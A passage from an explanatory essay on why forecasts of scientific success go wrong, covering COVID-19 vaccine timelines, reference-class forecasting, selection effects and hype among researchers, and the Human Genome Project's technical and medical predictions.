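| Vaccine for people at highest risk | March or April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | September or October 2021 | June 2021 | Late spring 2021 |

The first two milestones came before the typical earliest date, and the third came at about that date. The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that the vaccine worked, but Pfizer announced 90% efficacy. In a follow-up study, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022), Kane, Moyer and colleagues concluded that the experts had been too pessimistic and that the early-2021 date in the media was more accurate. US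 officials had given the same date, although they had reasons to sound hopeful.

At least one forecast based on expert opinion was closer. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) used interviews with experts to model all the candidate vaccines together. They estimated a 50% chance that a strict regulator would approve one by the end of April 2021, and an 85% chance by the end of that year. The first US authorisation, in December 2020, was early but not surprising on those figures.

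These results are consistent with the psychological explanation of the planning fallacy, which concerns people's own projects. The 28 specialists, mostly academics, were forecasting a worldwide effort. In this they were like Buehler's observers, who also predicted dates that were too late. The results show that experts can be too pessimistic about their field, but one event is little evidence of how often this happens.

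The usual pattern probably failed mainly because there were so many vaccine candidates. At the time of the survey, 22 vaccines were in human trials, three of them in the final phase, and the milestones required only one to succeed. If each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. The true figure was less certain because many candidates targeted the same viral protein, and a mistake about that protein could have made them all fail. Still, the field could succeed even if some trials were delayed. A timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* shows that AstraZeneca halted its final-phase trial in September and Johnson & Johnson halted its own in October. Pfizer still announced its results in November.

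Government funding shortened the timeline of each vaccine project. A company normally waits for the results of one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020, governments took on much of that financial risk, so companies could overlap trial phases and build up manufacturing before they knew whether a vaccine worked. The US government made a deal with AstraZeneca in May, for example, and gave Moderna $472 million as its final trial began in July. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* also credits the speed to new technologies such as mRNA vaccines, which contain genetic instructions for making a viral protein.

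According to the same review, vaccines typically take 10 to 15 years to develop. The specialists' best guess was that a vaccine would be publicly available less than two years after the virus appeared. It arrived several months earlier than they guessed. A forecast based only on the history of vaccines would have been wrong by about a decade, so in this case the specialists' forecast deserved a high weight.

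### Reference-class forecasting

Planners of large construction projects have turned the outside view into a formal method called reference-class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, helped develop it. His *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how the planner chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and uses it to forecast the new project.

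Suppose half of comparable tram lines cost at least 20% more than planned, and a fifth cost at least 50% more. A new line budgeted at £300 million then has a 50% chance of staying below £360 million and an 80% chance of staying below £450 million. The planner can estimate these chances without predicting which problems will arise. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first use of this method in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh.

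The evidence that the method helps is weaker than its reputation. In his paper, Flyvbjerg states that the method has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, but he has an interest in its success. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 on the basis of a study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, so the endorsement adds little independent support. Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed an earlier version, acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

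Buehler found that using past experience removed the average bias but did not reduce the typical error for one person. This suggests that the approach is still valuable to a government that funds a hundred projects, since its overruns and savings would roughly cancel out. Someone who wants to know when one particular project will finish would get a less biased estimate, but it may not be any closer to the actual date.

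Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets, since projects in different technologies may have absolute costs that aren't comparable. This answers the common objection that truly new research has no proper reference class. Delays can be compared in the same way. Nobody has run a commercial fusion plant, for example, but fusion researchers have published many schedules, and anyone can check how far the field fell behind them. Buehler's thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. If that ratio held for the blood test, which is only a guess, a two-year plan would take more than three years.

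This reply only partly works. As with the clinical trials, a ratio taken only from finished projects is too favourable, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of failure separately. The forecast can also depend heavily on the class chosen. "New vaccines" implied 10 to 15 years, while "urgent projects with many competing teams and almost unlimited money" would have implied far less, though with few past cases to count. Almost any researcher can describe a project so that it falls into a favourable class.

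A useful check on such descriptions is Kahneman's last question to Fox, which was what made their team better placed than the others. Fox could think of nothing. A vaccine researcher asked the same question in June 2020 could have pointed to 22 candidates already in human trials and to governments willing to pay before the results were in. Outsiders could verify both facts at the time, which made them good reasons to expect a vaccine much sooner than the base rate implied.

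## Who enters a field and what they gain from optimism

The planning fallacy starts when someone makes a plan, but researchers may already be too optimistic by then. People tend to join fields they expect to succeed, and once they have joined, confidence can bring them money, staff and attention.

### Why optimists enter a field

A student who thinks that a blood test for pancreatic cancer is impossible will probably not spend five years trying to build one. The researchers who do try are therefore mostly people who found the idea promising before they knew much about it. If the most discouraged researchers later leave, the average optimism of those who remain can rise even while the field's prospects get worse. In Brown and Michael's interviews about pig-organ transplants, one speaker mentions that many people became depressed about the work and left.

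*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, looked for signs of this selection in forecasts of when AI would match human abilities. For each prediction in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of public predictions, it estimated the first year in which the forecaster seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. It then separated people who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers.

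| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the typical researcher elsewhere in AI. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by at least sixty.

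In a separate analysis, AI Impacts argued that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated traits, such as general optimism. If those traits influence who enters the field, its members will expect success sooner than equally well-informed people chosen at random. AI Impacts estimated that this bias makes AGI researchers' forecasts at most about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. It thought most of the error would be in the AGI researchers' forecasts, because they are the smaller group, and a few optimists leaving a large group for a small one hardly change the large group's average. The bias also affects summaries of expert opinion, since 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers.

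These data can't show how much of the gap is bias. The collection has only 41 predictions, made over at least 12 years, all by people who chose to forecast publicly. AI Impacts also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave similar answers. Most importantly, expertise could produce the same gap, since some people may have gone into AGI research because they realised before others how fast AI could improve. The AGI researchers' median year is still in the future, so nobody can yet say which group was closer.

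### The winner's curse

Selection can bias a field's forecasts through the winner's curse, even if nobody is optimistic by temperament. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose half of all research fields have a 40% chance of reaching their goal within ten years, and the other half have a 20% chance. Students estimate these chances before choosing a field, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, so their estimates are right on average. A student can only arrive at 50% by overestimating a field whose chance is 40%. If students join only fields they rate at 50%, everyone who joins has overestimated the field by ten points.

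In this example, estimates are half signal and half noise, since the true chances vary exactly as much as the errors do. The average field has a 30% chance, the student's estimate is 50%, and the truth is 40%, half-way back to the average. The general rule is

expected true value = average + s × (estimate − average)

where s is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between fields. The rule is exact here, and also when true values and errors both follow bell curves. If the errors had three times the variance of the real differences, s would be 0.25, and the expected chance for a field rated at 50% would be only 35%. The curse should therefore be worst in new fields, where students have little evidence to go on.

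Self-selection can also make weak fields look united. If students rate each field's chance of success 10 points too high or too low, equally often, and join only fields they rate at 30% or more, a field with a 40% chance would attract both those who rated it at 30% and those who rated it at 50%. Its members would disagree, but their average would be correct. A field with a 20% chance would attract only those who rated it at 30%, so its members would all agree and all be too optimistic.

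People learn more about a field after they enter it, which should reduce the error unless those who learn discouraging things leave. An outsider who has already subtracted the average amount by which the field's past forecasts exceeded the results has corrected for selection, and should not correct for it again.

### What an outsider can learn from an interested expert

Selection makes a field's researchers sincerely optimistic, but they may also exaggerate on purpose, because the listener's decision affects them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much a listener can learn in that situation. In their model, an informed "sender" gives a message to a "receiver", who then makes a decision that affects both. The message affects their payoffs only through that decision, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true.

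Suppose a project's promise is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the head of the laboratory knows that value. A funder wants to award £1,000 for each point of promise. The head always wants £10,000 more than that, and both dislike an award more the further it is from the amount they want.

If the funder believed exact numbers, the head would add ten points to each one. A funder who expected this would subtract ten, the head would respond by adding twenty, and soon the numbers would be useless. But the funder can still believe the head about whether the promise is below or above 30. The funder awards £15,000 if the head says "below" and £65,000 if the head says "above", amounts that suit the middle of each range. A head whose project has a promise of exactly 30 wants £40,000, and each award misses that by £25,000. The smaller award is closer to what the head wants if the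 promise is lower than 30, and the larger one is closer if it is higher, so the head has no reason to lie.

This head can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. A head who wanted only £2,000 extra could distinguish five, while one who wanted £25,000 extra or more could convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that the sender in their model always, in effect, reports only the range that contains the truth. Similarly, when a laboratory head who needs money calls a project "very promising", the funder may learn that it isn't one of the hopeless ones, but may learn nothing from whether the head says "two years" or "three years".

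The funder in this model gets less detail but isn't misled, because the funder knows exactly how much the head wants to exaggerate, which patients and newspaper readers usually don't know. The model also assumes that the head knows the truth, so a listener who corrects only for deliberate exaggeration will miss the sincere optimism that comes from selection and poor planning.

An outsider can learn more by asking for evidence than by asking for an opinion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Sobel and Crawford's with models in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A laboratory head with good results on new blood samples would usually want to show them to a funder. If the head refuses to share the results, the funder has some reason to suspect they are poor, though the head may only be protecting a patent.

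### Hype in grant applications and papers

An optimistic forecast can help researchers win a grant, recruit students, attract investors or persuade a minister that their field matters. Companies that develop AI have similar reasons to sound confident. Brown and Michael point out that scientific entrepreneurs gain immediately when a promise raises a company's share price, while investors, patients and the public bear most of the harm if it later fails. When hopes for one technology fade, the entrepreneurs can move to a newer one.

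The language of science has become more promotional. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 summaries of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1985 and 2020. They identified 139 adjectives often used for promotion, such as "groundbreaking". An adjective qualified if more than 30% of its uses seemed promotional, meaning the writer could have cut it or used a neutral word without changing the information. The share of summaries with at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% to 97%. "Novel" increased the most, while "important" and "major" became less common.

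Published papers show a similar trend. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte tracked how often 25 positive and 25 negative words appeared in abstracts from 1974 to 2014. Millar and colleagues report that the positive words became almost nine times as common and the negative words about 2.6 times as common. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found that sensational words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, faster than in fields outside machine learning.

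Some of the recent increase may come from AI writing tools. The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, when these tools became widely available. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that 20 words favoured by AI became more than twice as common between 2015 and 2025, in both the abstracts and main text of papers. AI cannot explain the earlier rise of promotional language in grant applications, but the NIH may have encouraged it. NIH reviewers score applications on criteria that include "significance" and "innovation". *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* notes that 138 of the 139 promotional words also became more common in the NIH's own funding announcements.

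Millar and colleagues studied only successful applications, so they could not tell whether hype helps applicants win funding. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 11,000 funded and rejected applications, most of them to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. About 1% of the words in a typical application were promotional. After adjusting for the applicant's record and other differences, the estimated chance of funding at the foundation rose from 14% for the least promotional applications to 22% for the most promotional.

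This does not prove that promotional language helped applicants win funding. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, found that promotional applications to the same foundation tended to be more innovative, as measured by how unusually they combined earlier research. Applicants may use words like "novel" more often when their ideas really are new. But new ideas aren't necessarily likely to work, so even if promotional language accurately describes a project's originality, it could be a poor guide to whether the project will succeed.

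### Exaggeration in press releases

Comparing a press release with the journal article it describes can show whether a particular claim is exaggerated, which counting promotional words cannot. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) made this comparison for 462 press releases from leading UK universities in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*. Of the press releases about correlations, 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the article did. Of those about research on animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the article in applying the results to people. The second kind of exaggeration is more relevant to success forecasts because it treats a technical result as if it were already close to practical use.

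When a press release overstated what non-human research meant for people, 86% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 10% when the press release did not. This method would miss any exaggeration in the journal articles themselves.

The universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating. Half of the press releases that exaggerated the relevance of non-human research got news coverage, compared with 43% of the others, and chance could easily explain the difference. Adding caveats did not appear to reduce coverage either. Universities may also be able to change the habit. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that exaggerated causal claims later became less common, although the timing alone doesn't show that the research was responsible.

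### Reasons for caution and promises that help themselves

Researchers also have reasons to understate their prospects. A scientist who promises too much may lose colleagues' trust, and a problem that looks nearly solved may stop attracting money. The promotional words that Millar and colleagues counted include some that make a problem sound worse, such as "dire", "unmet" and "elusive". Grant applicants have to argue that the problem is unsolved and that their project will help solve it. They may therefore underestimate what the field has achieved and overestimate what it will achieve next.

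Modest forecasts can also attract support. In *Sociology of low expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams studied a clinical team that used deep brain stimulation to treat children and young people with movement disorders, and found that cautious, uncertain statements about the future could give a project momentum. Such caution may be most common where doctors have to meet the patients who would be disappointed if a treatment fell short.

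Some people gain from pessimism about a field other than their own. Brown and Michael note that a researcher's warning that stem cells will disappoint may itself make it harder for the field to win allies. An outsider who asks a rival for a second opinion is likely to get one biased toward pessimism.

A confident forecast can also make success more likely by attracting investment. This is a central idea in the sociology of expectations, the subject of the journal editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). An article that helped to establish the field, quoted by Making Science Public, calls expectations "performative" because they attract the allies that a project needs.

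Such a forecast can still be much too high. Suppose the blood test has a 10% chance of success without a grant and a 40% chance with one, and the laboratory wins the grant by forecasting 80%. The forecast has made success four times as likely, but 80% is still twice the true probability. Money and allies help more with some obstacles than with others. For example, promises of new medicine helped pay for the human genome sequence, but the medicine did not arrive on time. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002 to study such promises, says that new fields often depend on visionary claims and that early hype often far exceeds what follows.

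### Bench researchers, leaders and the certainty trough

If confidence helps to raise money, the people who do the experiments may be less confident than those who promote them. The "trough" in MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998) is the lower uncertainty of people who use or promote a technology's results, compared with those who produce them and see how messy the work is. Uncertainty is high again among people who oppose the technology or favour a rival. MacKenzie rejected the assumption that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it.

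The trough can change as evidence builds up. Even many of the users and promoters Brown and Michael interviewed had come to doubt pig organs once the early hopes faded. But they did few interviews, and one of the most sceptical bench researchers worked in an institute known for cloning, so the scepticism about stem cells may have reflected competition as well as experience.

Through interviews and observation, Lahsen found exceptions among climate modellers, who were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. Lahsen also found it hard to separate producers from users, because many groups contribute to a climate model.

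The clinical trials described earlier also seem to contradict the trough, since principal investigators were close to the research and still too optimistic. This may be because they were promoters as well as producers, or because doubting existing results is different from doubting one's own plan. A researcher may know why last month's blood samples gave unreliable readings and still expect to fix the problem by spring.

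Trusting bench researchers and ignoring leaders would be too simple. Bench researchers know more about which experiments keep failing, and they may have less to gain from publicity. But they also chose the field, and they may know little about funding, regulators or other laboratories. Junior researchers aren't always more restrained, either. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the youngest applicants used nearly 50% more promotional language than the oldest, perhaps because they had shorter records to rely on.

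It makes more sense to ask each group about what it can see. Bench researchers can say which step fails most often and whether anyone has repeated the best result. Leaders can say whether the money is secure and how many other laboratories are trying different methods. When the two groups disagree about whether a technical step works, the bench researcher's doubt should usually count for more, because it comes from experience and often goes against the researcher's interests. People who have left the field are also worth asking, because surveys of current researchers miss their doubts, though some of these people may now work for a rival.

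## Genomics: the sequence came early and the medicine came late

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters. Its leaders made forecasts about a technical target, the sequence itself, and a practical benefit, better medicine. The two sets of forecasts turned out very differently, even though the same insiders made them.

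### The plan and the result

Francis Collins set out the project's schedule in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999). He directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), one of the project's main funders. The original planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion. The leaders later brought the finishing date forward, and in 1999 added an earlier date for a rough draft.

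| Goal | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished sequence, original plan | 2005 | April 2003 |
| Finished sequence, 1998 plan | 2003 | April 2003 |
| Draft of 90% of the sequence, 1999 plan | Spring 2000 | Announced June 2000 |
| Cost | $3 billion | About $3 billion |

The final cost comes from *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, a history by Ledbetter and Utz on NHGRI's website. Eric Green, the institute's director in 2020, wrote in Scientific American's *A Vision for the Next Decade of Human Genomics Research* that the project cost less than planned.

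These results depend partly on what "finished" means. The project called its 2003 sequence "essentially complete", which allowed for some gaps. In 2020, Green described the first end-to-end sequence of a single human chromosome as a recent achievement. If success had required a sequence without gaps, the project would have been many years late.

Still, the leaders forecast their own work well, and they had good evidence for their forecasts. By the time of the 1999 lecture, researchers had published a map of genetic markers a year ahead of schedule, and about 15% of the sequence was finished or nearly finished. Most of the remaining work was of the same kind, and laboratories in several countries could divide it. Two companies had also announced plans to sequence much of the genome, so the goal no longer depended on one project.

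Forecasts of the price of sequencing were, if anything, too cautious. According to a 2021 retrospective in the biotechnology magazine GEN, Collins expected around 2000 that a complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. By 2010, a genome cost $9,500, and Collins predicted in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that the price would fall below $1,000 in three to five years. He had ten more years of price data by then, and he got the date right.

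### What Collins expected by 2010

The 1999 lecture also described an imaginary visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. They show he has 2.5 times the usual risk of coronary artery disease, four times the usual risk of colon cancer and six times the usual risk of lung cancer. John's doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal. The news about lung cancer persuades him to stop smoking.

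In a reply published at the time, the US government's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention called the scenario optimistic because there was little investment in the studies needed to supply the data.

In 2000, Collins listed six predictions for 2010, and he reprinted the list word for word in the 2010 article. The table compares the list with the lecture.

| Subject | 1999 lecture | 2000 list |
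|---|---|---|
| Predicting disease | A healthy man learns his risks of several common diseases from 15 tests | Predictive tests will be available for a dozen conditions |
| Prevention | Drugs matched to his genes make his heart risk normal, and he stops smoking | Ways to reduce risk will be available for several of these conditions |
| Family doctors | They practise most genetic medicine | Many will begin to practise it |
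| Drug response | The field "has blossomed" | Not mentioned |
| Gene therapy and new drugs | Many more years of research, with no date | Not mentioned |
| Embryo testing | Not mentioned | It will be widely available, and people will fiercely debate its limits |
| Genetic discrimination | Protections must be in place for the vision to come true | The US will have a ban |
| Access | Not part of John's story | It will remain unequal |

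### Two scores for one decade

Joyner and Paneth, in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), judged the lecture a failure. They assessed six parts of its diagram, from finding the genes behind a disease to developing drugs, and concluded that none had met expectations. In heart disease, genetic scores added little to ordinary ways of predicting risk. Trials that used genetic tests to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin found no benefit. Since 1999, nobody had discovered a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, and a review of 18 studies found no support for the idea that learning about genetic risks changes people's behaviour. Joyner and Paneth add that smoking itself multiplies the risk by 20 to 100, which should already have given John a reason to stop.

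Collins, on the other hand, wrote in 2010 that all six predictions on the list had come true, "with some caveats".

Both scores are defensible because they apply to different forecasts. The lecture describes a patient who is healthier because of genetic tests, while the list mostly requires that certain things exist. A test can be "available" even if few doctors order it and the result seldom helps anyone, and "many" family doctors can "begin" to practise genetic medicine while most patients notice no change.

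Some of the predictions were also easy to get right. The 1999 lecture mentions three inherited disorders in which treatment already reduced disease, so the prediction about ways to reduce risk for "several" conditions was close to true when Collins made it. The predicted ban on discrimination depended more on Congress than on genomics. The prediction that access would remain unequal was a forecast of failure, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the medicine worked.

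Collins had made bolder forecasts that aren't on the list. According to GEN, he predicted that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to "reach the medical mainstream in the next decade or so", a much stronger claim than predicting that tests would be available. The list came from an old slide, so there is no reason to think Collins chose it in 2010 to get a good score. But a forecaster who has made many predictions can nearly always find a set that came true.

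Joyner and Paneth's scoring has problems too. The lecture gave no date for gene therapy or new drugs, and its diagram came with a warning that they would take much longer, so their absence in 2010 doesn't count against it. Joyner and Paneth also quote a separate statement from 2000, in which Collins predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years, but they wrote before the 20 years had passed. They also object that the genome project had no effect on life expectancy, which is a harder test than anything in John's story. They were arguing for moving research money away from genomics, so they had a reason to be strict.

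The best evidence on the lecture's forecast for 2010 comes from Collins, who had every reason to defend it. In the 2010 article in which he declared the list fulfilled, he also called the effects on clinical medicine "modest" and admitted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. So John's visit to the doctor was not typical of 2010, even though every item on the list had come true.

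### Why the medicine was late

John's results depended on many researchers' expectation that a fairly small number of common gene variants would account for much of the risk of common diseases. If so, researchers could compare the DNA of sick and healthy people, find the variants, and test patients for them.

Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, describes a 2007 study in which a large British consortium compared people with seven common diseases to people without them. The study found 24 places in the genome with strong statistical links to disease, but the effects were too small to predict usefully who would become ill. Later studies found many more variants with even smaller effects. Denny and Collins (2021), in *Precision Medicine in 2030*, report that many change the odds of a disease by less than 1%. That would raise a 10% risk to at most about 10.1%, whereas John's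 lung cancer result would have raised it to 60%.

The project could therefore succeed completely even if the medical forecast was wrong. Its leaders could speed up sequencing by buying more machines, but they could not change how many genes affect heart disease.

In a single paragraph in 2010, Collins again made forecasts about both technology and biology, looking about five years ahead. His prediction about the $1,000 genome was correct, but he was too hopeful about what cheaper sequencing would find. He expected it to reveal rare variants with larger effects, and thought much of the missing genetic risk would probably turn up. The UK10K project looked for such variants in a wide range of traits. In 2015, it reported no evidence of low-frequency variants with large effects, although it had sequenced only a few thousand people and could have missed very rare ones.

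Researchers are still working on common diseases. Denny and Collins argue that adding up many small genetic effects into a score can identify people whose risk is as high as that of people with some rare, harmful mutations. Sturdy reports that most experts still think these scores have little medical value.

Slow adoption by hospitals also delayed genomic medicine. Some genetic tests predict how a patient will respond to a drug, but Denny and Collins wrote in 2021 that only a few US medical centres had adopted tests of inherited variants for this purpose. They blamed complicated recommendations, a lack of clear evidence, and medical record systems that could not handle genetic data.

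### Does the long term make up for the short term?

In *A genome story*, Collins (2010) explained the slow start with what he called the "First Law of Technology", according to which people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate its long-term effects. He hoped genomics would bring a growing list of health benefits over the next one or two decades, "or however long it takes".

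Without dates, nobody can prove this law wrong, and it can make a failed forecast sound like a good sign. A fair test needs long-term forecasts written down in advance. Collins made several around 2000, and GEN reported most of them.

| Forecast from around 2000 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | First US approvals in 2017 and 2019 |
| Complete transformation of drug treatment | 2015 to 2020 | Not by 2019, according to Joyner and Paneth |
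| Doctors check drug response before prescribing | 2020 | Still relatively rare in 2021 |
| A genome costs less than $1,000 | 2030 | 2014 |
| Gene-based treatments exist for most diseases | 2040 | Not yet due |

The long-term forecast of the price was too cautious, which fits the law. But the medical forecasts for 2015 to 2020 were too optimistic, like those for 2010. The short-term forecasts of the sequence don't fit the law either, since the project finished early. In these few cases, whether a forecast concerned technology or medicine mattered more than its time horizon.

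GEN judged the predictions "fairly accurate overall" and described gene therapy as only a little later than expected, but seven years is a long delay for a ten-year forecast. Some of the specialists GEN interviewed ran companies in the field.

Genomics has since produced real medical successes. Denny and Collins point to new treatments for cystic fibrosis, spinal muscular atrophy and high blood lipids. In 2025, doctors treated an infant with gene editing designed for that one patient. Sano Genetics' *Top five scientific trends shaping precision medicine in 2025* (2025) reported that the child was developing well, but that it was too early to call the treatment a cure. PharmaTimes (2026) described another success from 2025, a treatment that slowed Huntington's disease. In NHGRI's *GMWG Council Update* (2026), a working group selected roughly 30 notable advances in genomic medicine from the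 previous year.

Supporters of genomics often cite cancer drugs as successes, but these drugs often help only small groups of patients. Crizotinib shrank the tumours of a patient whom Collins described in 2010, and about three-quarters of patients with the same genetic change responded to it, but only about 5% of people with lung cancer had that change. It is also hard to know how much the genome project contributed to such drugs. Regulators approved Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that supporters often cite, in 2001, two years before the sequence was finished, and researchers had been studying the genetics of tumours since the 1980s.

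Sturdy concluded in a review published in July 2025 that the benefits to patients had so far generally been modest or limited to fairly small populations, at a high cost. Most came in rare diseases and cancer. Rare diseases had received less attention when the genome project began, because researchers expected to explain the common ones soon. The early forecasts were right that new treatments would come, but wrong about when they would come and which patients would benefit.

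Researchers have found the genetic causes of diseases much faster than they have found treatments. Illumina's *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2026) reports that 61 conditions had a known genetic cause when the project began, and more than 6,000 do now. Illumina sells sequencing machines and now employs Green as its chief medical officer, yet it still describes turning discoveries into health benefits as a challenge for the future.

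### The bet on the number of genes

In May 2000, Ewan Birney took a notebook around a conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and asked scientists who were sequencing the human genome to bet on how many of its genes contain instructions for making proteins. Birney, who was helping to build a database of human genes, called the contest GeneSweep.

By April 2003, more than 460 people had bet on the number of human genes, with guesses ranging from under 30,000 to about 200,000. The first 228 bets averaged 62,598, according to the Foresight Institute's *gene scientists bet on size of human genome*. Shortly before the contest closed, UCT News' *gene fever sweeping the world* (2003) put the average at 61,170. The official count was 24,847, and Lee Rowen, who had sequenced part of chromosome 14, won with a bet of 25,947. Later research lowered the count to about 20,000, roughly a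 third of the average bet.

Many scientists had reasoned that a human must need far more genes than a tiny worm, which has about 20,000. In the 1999 lecture, Collins gave the human total as "80,000 or so" without warning that it might be badly wrong. Averaging hundreds of bets did not help much, because so many people shared the mistaken idea.

Some participants had better evidence. Hugues Roest-Crollius had compared human DNA with pufferfish DNA, counted the stretches that matched, and divided by the number of matches in a typical known gene. The low end of his estimate was about 27,000 genes. Birney remembers thinking, "This guy's mad!" Rowen had noticed that some genes were enormous, and concluded that there might be fewer genes than people thought. Oliver Jaillon, who worked at the same French centre as Roest-Crollius, was one of two runners-up.

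The bets were not forecasts of success, and scientists had little to gain from guessing too high, so hype is an unlikely explanation for their error. That makes the error more informative. Although these scientists could predict when they would finish the sequence, most could not predict what they would find in it, and forecasts of new medicine depended on those findings.

### How often promising discoveries become treatments

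Genomics is only one field, and a famous one. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) provide a broader base rate in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They found 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly claimed a discovery could lead to a new treatment or way of preventing disease. They then checked what had become of each discovery by October 2002, about 19 to 23 years later.

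| Stage reached by October 2002 | Discoveries | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

Most discoveries dropped out before any randomised trial. Of the 19 with a favourable trial, only five were licensed. With so few successes, the true licensing rate for similar discoveries could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

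Discoveries that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to do so, so outsiders can update a forecast as a discovery gets older. If researchers have been promising a treatment for 12 years and nobody has tried it in people, describing the work as still early is probably too optimistic.

Discoveries moved into human testing about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry, although the true figure could be from 3 to 19 times. Companies may speed up the work by paying for it, or they may choose the discoveries that are easiest to test. Either way, a company's involvement was a sign that a discovery would reach human testing sooner, and government funding was a similarly good sign for the COVID-19 vaccines.

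The study is an imperfect base rate for success forecasts. The articles claimed promise and did not all give a date, so a discovery that became a treatment in 2010 would count as a failure here even though the article's claim could still be right. Some discoveries may also have contributed to treatments that the study did not count. And the base rate is for one discovery, while Collins was forecasting the results of a whole field, which has better odds because, as with the COVID-19 vaccine candidates, only one of many attempts has to succeed. With 20 independent discoveries at 5% each, the chance of at least one licensed treatment would be 64%, though a shared mistake, such as the one about common gene variants, would lower it.

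### The predictions for 2030

NHGRI published ten "bold predictions" for 2030 in its *Strategic vision for improving human health at The Forefront of Genomics* (2020). They include technical targets, such as making a complete genome sequence routine for any research laboratory, and practical benefits, such as making genomic tests as routine as blood counts in all clinical settings.

These predictions are closer to goals than to forecasts. The institute warned in its introduction, reprinted in the sceptical blog post *Bold predictions for human genomics by 2030* (2021), that most of them would probably not come fully true. Green wrote that it would be incredible if even two or three did. Gunter and Green (2023) called the predictions "provocatively audacious" in *To boldly go*. Someone who saw only the list, which uses "will" in nearly every sentence, could easily mistake a 20% or 30% chance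 for near certainty.

The seventh prediction has had the clearest interim assessment. NHGRI predicted that the label "variant of uncertain significance", which laboratories use when a genetic test finds a variant and nobody knows whether it is harmful, would be obsolete by 2030. *The clinical application of data from multiplex assays of variant effect* reports that at a workshop in July 2023, 34 of 39 participants disagreed that the label would be obsolete even by 2033. The participants were themselves working on methods for resolving such variants.

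Fowler and Rehm (2024) were more hopeful. In *Will variants of uncertain significance still exist in 2030?*, they argued that scientists would resolve many, and perhaps most, of the uncertain variants in coding regions by 2030. This claim is more modest than the original because it covers only the small part of the genome that contains the instructions for proteins, and it allows some variants there to remain uncertain. Both groups could turn out to be right. In January 2026, *Expanded Carrier Screening* still described uncertain variants, which may make up 5% to 10% of findings, as one of the main obstacles to testing prospective parents with large gene panels.

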